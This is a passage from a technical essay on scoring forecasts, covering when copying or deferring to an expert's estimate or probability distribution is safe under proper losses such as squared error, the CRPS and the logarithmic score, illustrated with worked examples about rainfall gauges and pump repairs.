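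Dana's expected squared error is 12.5 and Eli's is 2. Under the −log x loss, which depends on the ratio of outcome to report, Dana's expected loss is 0.010 and Eli's is 0.147. The two losses rank the forecasters differently, although both are strictly proper for the mean. The ratio loss puts much more weight on thresholds between 1 and 5, where Dana does better, than on those between 20 and 30, where Eli does better.

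The economist Andrew Patton studied such reversals in a 2015 working paper, published in 2020. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* summarises his finding that two losses for the same feature may rank two forecasts differently unless both forecasts come from correctly specified models and one forecaster's information includes all of the other's. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) adds error in estimating a model as another cause. Dana's and Eli's models are correctly specified, but neither forecaster has all of the other's information.

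When both conditions hold, the losses agree because the better-informed forecaster reports the mean given everything that either of them knows. Whatever facts they know, that report has the lowest expected loss under every loss in the family, so it also has the lowest loss on average.

Patton's conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* claims that all losses agree only for correctly specified forecasts with nested information, which is too strong. The climatologist who publishes 45 or 62 is too cautious, so his forecasts are not correctly specified, but every proper loss still favours them over her 54. Total trust allows the expert to move in the right direction but not far enough, while ruling out the clerk's error of making extreme figures too extreme.

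In practice, different losses will often give different rankings. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which covers rules for setting insurance premiums, does not generally expect one rule to dominate a comparable rule based on the same information. It therefore recommends selecting a single loss, and discusses a family of losses from Patton as a source of candidates. Gneiting notes that this family includes squared error and the ratio loss used for Dana and Eli. Under any member of the family, changing the currency multiplies every loss by the same factor, so converting an insurer's figures from euros to yen does not change which premium rule scores better.

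## Copying a number already seen

Once the climatologist has published, the manager needs to consider only the figure he gave. If he published 62, her best report is her updated expectation, 65. We write c(r) for this updated expectation, E[X | R = r], which also takes account of everything else she knows. For the same reason that m was her best report in December, c(r) is her best report now, under every loss that is strictly proper for the mean. So copying is optimal only if c(r) = r.

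Total trust does not imply this, because its lower bound at a threshold t averages over all figures at or above t. A figure that is slightly too high can satisfy the bound if the figures above it are reliable enough.

### Trusting a range of figures

In the spillway example, the manager totally trusts the expert but would report 0.5 after hearing his forecast of 0.6. In the original version by Dorst and colleagues, two equally likely possibilities remain when the expert says 0.6, and the event happens in only one of them. Neither the expert nor the forecaster can tell which one is actual, but the expert leans towards the one in which the event happens.

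Suppose somebody offers her a ticket for 55p that pays £1 if the spillway overflows. Her probability of an overflow is 0.5, so she would decline. If she lets the expert decide before she knows his opinion, he will buy the ticket if his probability is 1 or 0.6. She gains 45p in the first case, which has a probability of 1/4, and expects to lose 5p in the second, which has a probability of 1/2. Her overall expected gain is 8.75p, so she should let him decide. But if she has already heard him say 0.6, she should refuse the ticket. Hearing his opinion and then deciding for herself would be better still, with an expected gain of 11.25p.

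Alice, the overconfident forecaster in *Local Trust*, has four possible forecasts:

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | Probability of rain given her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

When Alice is at least 75% confident, the probability of rain is exactly 75%, because her days of certainty offset her overconfidence on the others. If the probability of rain after a 75% forecast were 69% instead of 70%, the probability after a forecast of at least 75% would be about 74%, and total trust would fail.

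Under squared error, a forecaster who always reports their initial 40% has an expected loss of 0.24. Repeating Alice's forecasts lowers this to 0.1458. Replacing her 75% with 70% lowers it by only another 0.0008, to 0.1450, so the correction is hardly worth making.

In other cases, correcting the expert's number matters far more than the decision to delegate. One reply in the discussion below the essay describes an adviser who says either 60% or 40% to somebody who starts at 50%. This person becomes certain of rain after hearing 60% and certain of dry weather after hearing 40%. Total trust holds, and repeating the adviser's forecasts lowers the expected squared loss from 0.25 to 0.16, but correcting them to 100% and 0% lowers it to zero. Total trust therefore puts no useful limit on how much accuracy someone can lose by copying.

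### What copying costs

Under squared error, reporting r instead of the adjusted report c adds (r − c)² to the expected loss. Averaging over the figures that the climatologist might publish gives

E[(R − X)²] − E[(c − X)²] = E[(R − c)²].

The loss from copying is the average squared gap between the published figure and the adjusted one. The climatologist's 45 is 2 too high and his 62 is 3 too low, so the loss is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5.

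Under another loss in the family, copying the figure r instead of making the adjusted report c(r) adds L(r, c(r)) to the expected loss. Under the −log x loss, copying the climatologist adds about 0.001 on average, while staying at 54 adds about 0.021. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the expectation also minimises the expected Bregman loss for lists of quantities, so the adjusted report is best for those too.

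Statisticians call this extra loss miscalibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) splits the expected loss of any forecast into uncertainty minus resolution plus miscalibration. Under squared error, uncertainty is the variance of X, and resolution is the variance of the adjusted report, which measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones. For the climatologist, this gives 344 − 121 + 6.5 = 229.5. Delegating to him gives a lower expected loss than reporting 54 because his resolution exceeds his miscalibration. Copying him without correction is optimal only if his miscalibration is zero.

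To express the cost in centimetres, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends taking its square root, which here is about 2.5.

In the bell-curve case, where the manager moves her estimate by β for each unit of surprise in the expert's figure, the adjusted report is m + β(R − m). The gap is (1 − β)(R − m), so copying costs (1 − β)²Var(R). With Var(R) set to 1, the expected squared loss changes as follows:

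| β | Reduction from delegating instead of reporting m | Reduction from adjusting instead of reporting m | Cost of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

At β = 0.5, the expert's figures seem useless to a forecaster who can only copy or ignore them, but they would still help one who moved halfway toward them.

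These are the manager's own expectations, and her estimate of β may be wrong. If the right value is 0.8 and she uses b instead, she adds (b − 0.8)²Var(R) to her loss. Copying means using b = 1, so adjusting beats copying only if her b is between 0.6 and 1. A manager who underrates the expert enough to use a b below 0.6 would do better to copy him.

She could estimate β from past years. Economists commonly use the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, in which they regress outcomes on forecasts and check whether the fitted line has a slope of 1 and passes through the origin. If it does, the forecasts need no linear correction.

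Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, give a real case in which the better forecast fails this test. They compare two models' daily forecasts of the variance of returns on an American share-index future from 2008 to 2022. The HAR model uses prices from within each trading day, and the GARCH model is a standard baseline. Their loss ranks forecasts the same way as the −log x loss.

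| Model | Average loss | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |

The test rejects calibration for HAR but not for GARCH. HAR was still the better choice, by a wide margin, for a forecaster who had to commit to one model in advance. After seeing HAR's figure, a forecaster could have improved on it slightly. The improvement is probably smaller than 0.034, because the correction and the losses come from the same data.

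The distinction matters in practice for banks, because regulators test their risk forecasts for calibration. Dimitriadis and Puke compare three methods of forecasting the return that a day's trading should fall below only 1% of the time. The method that simply uses the past 250 trading days has the highest loss, but it is the only one that passes the calibration test.

Some published forecasts need no obvious correction. Pohle finds no sign of miscalibration in the average forecasts of inflation and growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Forecasts for the next quarter are much less accurate than those for the current quarter because they contain less information, and a reader cannot supply the missing information by adjusting them.

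### Evidence the expert lacks

Even a perfectly calibrated figure may need adjusting if the manager knows something that the expert doesn't. Suppose the expert, a climatologist, puts a new gauge in a valley that has no rainfall records, so neither of them knows what a typical year there is like. The manager's own evidence points to 54 cm, with a normal error of standard deviation 10 cm. The climatologist's evidence points to 62 cm, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 5 cm.

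If she gives his figure a weight of w and hers the rest, the variance of the combined error is

100(1 − w)² + 25w²,

which is lowest at w = 0.8. The weights are proportional to precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so 0.01 for her and 0.04 for him. Her best report is therefore 0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × 62 = 60.4. Because the errors are normal, this average is also her expectation of X given both pieces of evidence, so no cleverer way of combining them would help.

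Her expected squared loss is 100 if she ignores him, 25 if she copies him, and 20 if she combines his estimate with hers. Copying discards a fifth of the available precision. If her evidence were as precise as his, copying would double her expected loss, from 12.5 to 25. If her standard deviation were 50, combining would only reduce the loss from 25 to 24.75, and she might as well copy.

This is the bell-curve case with a different cause. Given her own evidence, she expects his figure to be 54, with a variance of 125, and she moves 0.8 of the way towards whatever he publishes. The formula correctly gives a loss of 0.2² × 125 = 5. Her β is below 1 because a figure far from 54 is partly a sign that his error is large, not because the climatologist is overreacting.

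According to *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), if several forecasters start from the same probabilities, the one with more information has the better expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule. A manager who can combine both pieces of evidence is better informed than the climatologist, so copying his number lowers her expected score to his.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two kinds of complete deference that fit this contrast. You treat an adviser as an "expert" if you adopt her opinion as it stands, and as a "guru" if you adopt the opinion she would have if she also had your extra information. In his example, a forecaster gives rain a probability of 5% because she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You can trust her judgement completely and still think rain is much more likely than she does. The manager's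 60.4 is likewise what the climatologist would report if he had her evidence and assessed its precision as she does.

Taking an average is wrong, however, if the two estimates share evidence. Suppose instead that the valley has rainfall records pointing to 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 10, and that both forecasters have used them. The manager's separate evidence points to 70, also with a standard deviation of 10, so her estimate is 60. The climatologist's separate evidence points to 65, with a standard deviation of 5, so his is 62. An average of 60 and 62 would count the records twice. Counting everything once gives

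(0.01 × 50 + 0.01 × 70 + 0.04 × 65)/0.06 = 63.3,

which is higher than either estimate. Each of them has an independent reason to expect more rain than the records suggest, and the reasons add up.

Seeing the published number can also change what the manager thinks of the expert. Elga would follow his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she predicted a rain of eggplants. A manager who delegates cannot react this way. Suppose that one time in a thousand, whatever the weather, a misprint turns the climatologist's figure into 620. For the original gauge, this raises the expected squared loss of delegating by about 320, from 229.5 to about 550. The manager's own forecast of 54 is then the better plan in December. If she can wait for the figure, the possible misprint adds almost nothing to her expected loss, because she would recognise it.

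### Whether a proper rule penalises deference

A loss of the form L(x, y) depends only on the report x and the outcome y, so it cannot penalise deference itself. If two managers both report 62 and the gauge shows 50, each has a squared loss of 144, even if one worked on her forecast for a month and the other copied it in a minute.

If the aim is honest reporting, the scoring rule should not penalize copying. A manager who has nothing to add to a calibrated figure reports honestly by copying it, and changing the number to look independent would raise her expected loss. A manager with evidence of her own has an incentive to use it, because combining it with the figure lowers her expected loss from 25 to 20.

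That incentive is hard to detect in a short record. Under the normally distributed errors above, the yearly difference between the two squared losses averages 5 but has a standard deviation of about 21. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 72 yearly forecasts. An authority with ten years of forecasts would have trouble telling a copier from a forecaster who adds useful evidence.

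Some rules also encourage copying by rewarding people for answering questions they know nothing about. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyses the relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's own Brier score minus the community's average Brier score. It proves that a forecaster who wants the best relative score should submit the community's average forecast rather than skip a question, even if she knows nothing about it.

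Suppose two other people have given an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and a forecaster submits their mean, 0.4. If the event happens, her squared error is 0.36 and theirs average 0.40. If it doesn't, hers is 0.16 and theirs average 0.20. Her relative score, her error minus their average, is −0.04 in both cases, which is better than the zero she would get for skipping the question. When she submits the mean, her gain always equals the variance of the other forecasts, so she is certain to gain whenever they disagree.

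Subtracting the others' average doesn't change which report is best for a forecaster who answers, because she can't control that average. If she has a view of her own, she still does best to report it. The paper treats new users staying close to the community forecast and adjusting it slightly as a minor problem, since small adjustments may improve the crowd's forecast and the users get practice. The larger problem it describes is that people who copy on many questions to collect points rarely update their forecasts.

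### Impressions and all-things-considered views

A rule that gives a copier and an expert the same grade still rewards some judgement, since the copier has to pick the right person to copy. But her score is poor evidence of how well she would do alone.

*Independent impression*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two possible meanings of "what do you think?" An independent impression is a belief formed without deferring to other people's beliefs, while an all-things-considered belief allows for such deference. The entry traces the idea to a 2008 blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for it. An honest report, in the sense used here, always gives the all-things-considered belief. At the new gauge without records, the manager's independent impression is 54, and her all-things-considered estimate after the climatologist publishes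 62 is 60.4.

Grace (2017), in *Impression Track Records*, gives reasons for keeping a separate record of impressions. Forming a good first opinion and combining many people's opinions may be different skills, and a single record mixes them together. Track records are also mainly used to decide how much weight to give each source, which is easier when each record reflects only one source. But her default guess is that keeping two sets of records is probably too much effort, since people hardly manage to keep one.

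The order in which people speak matters too. In an example from *EA Concepts*, a post on the same forum, Aaron tells Max that he thinks rain is 60% likely. Max's own impression is 80%, but he averages the two and answers 70%. Aaron then averages his 60% with Max's 70% and gets 65%. Both followed the same rule, but Max's answer already included Aaron's opinion, so Aaron counts his own opinion twice and gives Max's evidence too little weight.

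When the authority asks the manager for her impression after the climatologist has published 62, and grades it by squared error, her expected loss is about 61 if she truthfully reports 54 but only 20 if she reports 60.4. This gives her a strong incentive to present 60.4 as her impression.

If the authority knows that she gave the climatologist a weight of 0.8, it can work backwards from 60.4 to recover her own impression, (60.4 − 0.8 × 62)/0.2 = 54. But dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the report by five. If she had rounded her report to 60, the authority would have inferred an impression of 52. If it wrongly thought that the weight was 0.7, it would have inferred about 56.7 from the exact report.

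Even if managers must report before the climatologist publishes, their opinions aren't purely independent. *Independent impression* relates that the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a fact somebody has recently looked up in an encyclopedia belongs to their impression or to their belief. The manager's 54 relies on other people's measurements and on methods she learned from others. For scoring, the authority can avoid Hanson's question by naming the forecasts that managers must not see before they report. Their opinions are then independent of the climatologist's new figure, though perhaps not of his earlier ones.

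## Scoring and copying a whole probability distribution

The manager estimates that the pump repair will take 3.6 hours, but someone with very different beliefs could give the same estimate. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the shaft is cracked and the repair will take 12 hours, while someone else might be certain that it will take 3.6. Suppose the town has ten hours of water in its tanks, running dry would cost £5,000, and a standby tanker costs £500. Given the manager's beliefs, the tanker is worth booking because it avoids an expected loss of £1,000, but nobody could work that out from her estimate alone.

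In an early version of *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) argue for this reason that forecasts should be probability distributions. A loss for such forecasts compares a whole distribution with one outcome. If the loss is strictly proper, she again minimizes her expected loss only by reporting her actual belief.

### The continuous ranked probability score

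For any threshold t, a distribution gives some probability F(t) to the event that X is at most t. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes the squared error of that probability and adds it up over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the outcome is at most t and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel trace it to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler and call it the most popular rule in meteorology for quantities of this kind.

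The manager gives 1, 2 and 12 hours probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so her F(t) is 0.4 between 1 and 2 hours and 0.8 between 2 and 12. Her loss is

- 0.6² × 1 + 0.2² × 10 = 0.76 if the repair takes 1 hour;
- 0.4² × 1 + 0.2² × 10 = 0.56 if it takes 2 hours;
- 0.4² × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 6.56 if it takes 12 hours.

Her expected loss is 1.84. Under squared error, her best report at each threshold is her true probability. Reporting a different distribution G instead of her true distribution F would add ∫ (G(t) − F(t))² dt to her expected loss.

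If she reports a single number x as if she were certain of it, her F(t) jumps from 0 to 1 at x. The squared error is then 1 at every threshold between x and y and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is |x − y|, the absolute error. A forecaster who may enter only one number under the CRPS should therefore enter her median. For the pump, entering the median gives an expected loss of 2.40, compared with 1.84 for the full distribution.

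The CRPS also equals the average distance between the outcome and a number drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. For the 12-hour repair, this is 8.4 − 1.84 = 6.56. This form is convenient when the forecast is a set of simulated outcomes from a computer model instead of a formula.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f(y) is the forecast's density at the outcome y, meaning the probability per hour very close to y. If only a few outcomes are possible, the probability of the outcome replaces the density. A forecaster who believes g but reports f increases their expected loss by the average of log(g/f) under g. This average is zero if f and g are the same and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper.

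| Repair time | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 2 hours | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 12 hours | 6.56 | 1.61 |

The logarithmic score is the same for 1 and 2 hours because the manager thinks them equally likely. The CRPS is lower for 2 hours, which is nearer the middle of her forecast. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software library, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper loss that depends on the forecast solely through the density at the outcome. Its defenders see this as a virtue because the score doesn't depend on what could have happened but didn't.

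The drawback is that the logarithmic score gives no credit for near misses. Suppose two mechanics each give a 12-hour repair a probability of 0.1. The first puts the remaining 0.9 on 11 hours, and the second puts it on 1 hour. If the repair takes 12 hours, both have a logarithmic score of 2.30, but their CRPS values are 0.81 and 8.91, respectively.

The logarithmic score also penalizes surprises more heavily than the CRPS does. If the manager had ruled out a cracked shaft and split her probability evenly between 1 and 2 hours, a 12-hour repair would have raised her CRPS from 6.56 to 10.25, but her logarithmic score would have been infinite. For a bell-curve forecast, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the miss, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the miss when the miss is large. One extreme reading can therefore dominate a forecaster's average logarithmic score. That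 seems appropriate for an insurer, who could be ruined by treating a possible event as impossible, but not for a network of gauges that sometimes break.

### Hours and log hours

Taking logarithms of the repair time multiplies every forecaster's density at the outcome by y. This subtracts log y from every logarithmic score, so the differences between forecasters' logarithmic scores stay the same. Differences in CRPS change because the distances between thresholds change.

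Dana and Eli, the mechanics who faced repairs of 1, 5, 20 or 30 hours, show how much this can matter. Dana can tell the two short repairs apart, and Eli the two long ones. A mechanic who cannot tell two repairs apart now gives each a probability of one half.

| Expected loss | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS in hours | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| CRPS in log hours | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic score, either scale | 0.35 | 0.35 |

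Eli does better in hours because he is uncertain between 1 and 5 hours, a gap of four, while Dana is uncertain between 20 and 30, a gap of ten. Dana does better in log hours because 30 is only one and a half times 20, while 5 is five times 1. They tie under the logarithmic score because, half of the time, each is uncertain between two equally likely repairs.

Something similar happens when an authority averages scores across gauges. Suppose annual rain has a standard deviation of 20 cm at a mountain gauge and 2 cm at a desert one. A bell curve whose centre is wrong by half a standard deviation worsens the CRPS ten times as much at the mountain gauge as at the desert one, but it worsens the logarithmic score by 0.125 at both. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) describes a scaled CRPS designed to remove this dependence on scale while keeping many of the original's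 advantages.

### Weighting the thresholds

Grading in log hours gives the same result as staying in hours and giving the threshold t a weight of 1/t. Any other non-negative weight w(t) also leaves a proper loss, the threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² w(t) dt.

Suppose the authority cares only whether a repair outlasts the ten hours of water in the tanks, and by how much. It can give thresholds above 10 hours a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The manager's loss is then 0.2² × 2 = 0.08 for a short repair and 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 for a 12-hour one. The authority would get the same losses if it raised every duration below 10 hours to 10, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computed the ordinary CRPS. This loss is proper but not strictly proper, because it stays the same however she divides her probability between 1 and 2 hours. Giving the other thresholds a small positive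 weight makes it strictly proper.

The weight must depend on the threshold, not the outcome. If the authority instead kept the ordinary CRPS but graded only repairs that lasted more than ten hours, the manager's best report for every repair would be that it is certain to take 12 hours.

Matheson and Winkler's construction works with any proper loss for yes-or-no events, not just squared error. Using the logarithmic loss gives the continuous ranked logarithmic score. Like the CRPS, this score depends on how far the forecast's probability lies from the outcome, but it is infinite if, across some interval of thresholds, the forecaster was certain that the outcome would fall on the wrong side.

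### Honesty and quality

A loss that rewards honest reports need not be a good measure of how good the reports are. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, illustrate this with someone who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. The Brier score is the same for every toss however it lands, so the average is the same for 100 heads as for 50. A statistical test would reject the forecasts after 100 heads, while the average loss gives no hint of trouble. (A rival who had said 90% each time would have had a far lower loss, so the trouble does show up in a comparison.)

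Their second example has two forecasters who each make 1,000 rain forecasts, 100 at each of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1 day in 100 when the forecast is below one half and on 99 days in 100 when it is above. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the second badly miscalibrated, but the second has the lower loss on Brier's original scale, 0.18 against 0.34. The logarithmic score also favours the second.

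This ranking is defensible, although Nane and Cooke present it as a difficulty for proper scoring rules. Somebody who cancels a picnic whenever the forecast is above 50% will make the wrong choice on a quarter of days with the first forecaster and on one day in a hundred with the second. The second also does better in bets at every price between 5p and 95p in the pound, and the two tie at other prices. So the second does better under every strictly proper loss, not just the two that Nane and Cooke computed. Their example does show that a low loss isn't evidence of calibration.

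In *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, Cooke (2022) gives a more troubling example for the CRPS. Outcomes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, ruling out 30% of the outcomes. Another spreads his evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, ruling out 60%. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197, against 0.167 for the correct forecast. The second expert is more overconfident but scores no worse, because his forecast is centred in the right place. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, would give both an infinite expected loss, so a grader who cares about false certainty could use it instead.

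To combine experts' forecasts, Cooke weights the experts partly by a statistical test of whether outcomes fall between their stated percentiles as often as they should. Nane and Cooke compared this approach with a version of the CRPS that does not depend on units, using 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. Combinations based on that CRPS were competitive, but the CRPS penalised poor calibration less because it is insensitive to forecasts centred in the wrong place.

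These experts had stated only their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so anyone who computes a CRPS must fill in the rest of the distribution. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, tried two ways of doing so, and neither could effectively predict a percentile that they had removed. A CRPS computed from such data partly reflects how the analyst filled in the distribution.

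### When delegating a distribution is safe

A manager who delegates on a yes-or-no event submits only the expert's probability. Levinstein's *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (2023) settles this case with a theorem. As Dorst and colleagues state it, a forecaster satisfies Simple Trust on an event if and only if she expects the expert's probability to do at least as well as her own under every continuous, strictly proper loss for that event that always falls as the probability moves towards the truth. For a single event, Simple Trust must include the upper bound as well as the lower one. Levinstein wrote with objective chance in mind, but the result holds for any expert.

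An event is a quantity with the values 0 and 1, so this is also a special case of the theorem on estimates. Stating it for events is useful because the CRPS and its relatives are sums over events. Suppose the manager satisfies Simple Trust on "X is at most t" for every t. By Levinstein's theorem, she expects the mechanic's F(t) to have a loss no higher than her own at each threshold, whatever proper event loss the authority uses there. Adding over thresholds preserves this inequality, so she expects delegating to be at least as good under the CRPS, every threshold-weighted CRPS, the continuous ranked logarithmic score and any other loss of this form.

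The converse also holds if there are finitely many possible outcomes. If Simple Trust fails for "X is at most t", it also fails at every threshold between t and the next possible outcome, because neither F(t) nor the event changes there. The authority could then put nearly all the weight on those thresholds and use an event loss that emphasizes the probabilities where trust fails. The manager would then expect her own distribution to do better.

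The CRPS alone requires much less. In a case adapted from Dorst and colleagues, the manager assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to repairs of 1, 2 and 12 hours. If the repair will be short, the mechanic assigns 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the shaft has cracked, he cannot tell what is wrong and assigns the same probabilities as she does. Learning that he is 90% confident of a one-hour repair would make her only 80% confident of one, so Simple Trust fails. If he could buy tickets on her behalf that cost 85p and pay £1 after a one-hour repair, she would expect to lose money.

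But delegating to him lowers her expected CRPS from 2.74 to about 1.42. Squared error weights all probabilities from 0 to 1 equally. The mechanic's forecast for "at most 1 hour" does worse than hers only at ticket prices between 80p and 90p, and its advantage between 40p and 80p is sixteen times as large as its disadvantage there. The CRPS also averages over thresholds, so he could do worse than her across one range of hours and make up for it in another.

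### The logarithmic score needs more trust

Trust on every event of the form "X is at most t" does not make delegation safe under the logarithmic score. Suppose a different mechanic is equally likely to give each of three reports, which are that the job will certainly take 1 hour, that it will certainly take 12 hours, or that there is a 50% chance of each. The manager thinks he is right whenever he is certain. If he reports the even split, she would give 1, 2 and 12 hours probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

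The forecaster satisfies Simple Trust at every threshold. For instance, her probability that the repair takes at most 1 hour is 0.7 given that the expert is at least 50% confident of this, and 0.2 given that he is at most 50% confident. But there is a 1 in 15 chance that the expert gives a 2-hour repair zero probability and the repair then takes 2 hours, so delegating to him has an infinite expected logarithmic score. The infinite score comes from the event "exactly 2 hours", which the CRPS never scores directly.

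For a guarantee under every proper loss, she needs Value on the question of how long the repair will take. Choosing which distribution to submit is a decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer, and under a proper loss the expert would choose his own. (This assumes finite losses, which the logarithmic score guarantees only if nobody gives a possible outcome zero probability.)

Value is also necessary, because any menu of options can be turned into a proper loss. The authority takes the option that looks best under the submitted distribution and charges the forecaster the negative of that option's payoff. Adding a tiny multiple of the Brier score makes the loss strictly proper. In the earlier contract case, the manager satisfied Simple Trust on every event, but all three climatologists would have signed. The loss in that case would be the money lost on the contract, and the manager would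 expect to lose about zero with her own distribution and about £260 with the expert's.

### Delegating a median

A manager graded by absolute error needs to know when to delegate her median. Let M be the expert's median. Absolute error charges 1 for each threshold between the report and the outcome, however far the outcome lies beyond it. At a threshold t above the manager's own median, the two reports differ only if M exceeds t. His then costs 1 if X is at most t, and hers costs 1 if X exceeds t, so the expected loss from delegating minus that from reporting her own median is

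p(M > t) × (1 − 2p(X > t | M > t)).

When t is above her own median, delegating is no worse at t if X exceeds t with probability at least one half, given that M exceeds t. When t is below her own median, the condition is that X is at most t with probability at least one half, given that M is at most t. Together, for every t, these conditions are the median's counterpart of total trust. If they hold, delegating is expected to do at least as well as her own median under absolute error and every other loss of the form |g(x) − g(y)| with g increasing. If either condition fails at some t, her own median is expected to do better under some loss in that family.

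Suppose her original belief about the pump, with a median of 2 hours, combines with a mechanic's stated medians as follows, in chances out of a hundred:

| His median | 1 hour | 2 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 21 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 18 |

When he says 12, the repair takes 12 hours with probability 0.6, and when he says 1, it takes 1 hour with probability 0.8. Both conditions hold, and delegating lowers her expected absolute error from 2.40 to 1.56. If she mistook his medians for means, total trust would fail, because her mean repair time after hearing 12 is only 8 hours. The mean, unlike the median, depends on how far the repair falls short of 12 hours.

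The median's condition is Simple Trust on "X is at most t" at the one-half confidence level, since M exceeds t exactly when the expert gives that event a probability below one half. (If he has several medians, M is the lowest.) Other quantiles correspond to other levels. For the 0.9 quantile, if the expert's quantile exceeds t, X must exceed t with probability at least 0.1. If his quantile is at most t, X must be at most t with probability at least 0.9. Trusting the expert at every threshold therefore amounts to trusting all his quantiles.

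### Copying a distribution already seen

If the manager copies the expert's published distribution instead of reporting her own updated one, her expected loss rises. The increase is the integrated squared gap between the two distributions under the CRPS, and the average log ratio between them under the logarithmic score. For example, if the mechanic is 90% confident of a one-hour repair and the manager's updated confidence is 80%, copying him adds 0.01 to her expected loss under the CRPS and 0.044 under the logarithmic score.

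If he gives her own probabilities back to her, copying him worsens her score far more. He does this only when the shaft has cracked, so she can infer the outcome from a forecast that looks uninformative. She should report 12 hours with certainty, which has a loss of zero. Copying his distribution would give her a CRPS of 2.66.

Under the logarithmic score, the main danger in copying is that the expert has mistakenly given some outcome no probability. The forecaster can guard against this by submitting a mixture with 99% weight on his distribution and 1% on her own. Whatever happens, her loss is then at most 0.01 more than his, and at most 4.61 more than if she had submitted only her own distribution.

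## Scoring a group in which some forecasters copy

A manager who copies a good forecaster may get the best score she can and still make the authority's average less accurate. Suppose five managers forecast the same gauge, with independent errors of mean zero and variance v. The average of their reports has an error variance of 0.2v. If three of them copy a fourth, the fourth's error has a weight of 4/5 in the average and the fifth's has 1/5, so the variance rises to (16 + 1)v/25 = 0.68v, although each manager's expected squared error is still v.

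If the authority notices the copies and averages the two distinct numbers, the variance falls to 0.5v. It can't get back to 0.2v, because three managers never reported what they knew.

Copying a better forecaster does less harm. If the fourth manager's variance is v/4, each copier cuts her expected loss by three quarters, while the variance of the plain average rises only from 0.17v to 0.2v. With the best weights, however, the authority could have achieved a variance of 0.125v from five separate reports. *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2020) gives the usual explanation that crowds do well because individual errors tend to cancel, but people who share information start to make the same errors.

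### Double counting

Forecasters who have never seen each other's numbers can still share evidence. Suppose ten managers forecast rain in a valley whose records point to 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 10. Each also has equally precise private evidence, independent of everyone else's, and these private estimates average 70. Each manager correctly reports the midpoint of the records and her own evidence, so the average report is 60. But the records are only one of eleven equally good pieces of evidence, so the best estimate is (50 + 10 × 70)/11 = 68.2. The plain average has an expected squared error of 27.5, against 9.1 for the best estimate.

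The authority can't correct this from the ten reports alone, because an average of 60 could also come from records and private evidence that agree on 60. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a remedy that Palley and Soll proposed in 2019 and called pivoting. In pivoting, each forecaster also predicts what their peers will forecast.

In the valley, a manager's best guess at a colleague's private evidence is her own estimate of the rain, so she expects the colleague to report the midpoint of 50 and that estimate. The managers' own estimates average 60, and their predictions of their peers' reports average 55. The gap between these averages is half the gap between 60 and the figure in the records, so the authority can work out that the figure in the records is 50 and that the private evidence averages 70.

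This requires the authority to know how much weight the managers gave the records. If it thought the weight was one third instead of one half, it would infer 45 and 67.5. The managers also need a reason to answer the second question carefully. The authority can provide one by scoring that answer with squared error against the peers' actual average. The method can recover only evidence that affected the reports. If all ten managers copy a published 62, they will all predict that their peers say 62, so their answers to the second question will add no information.

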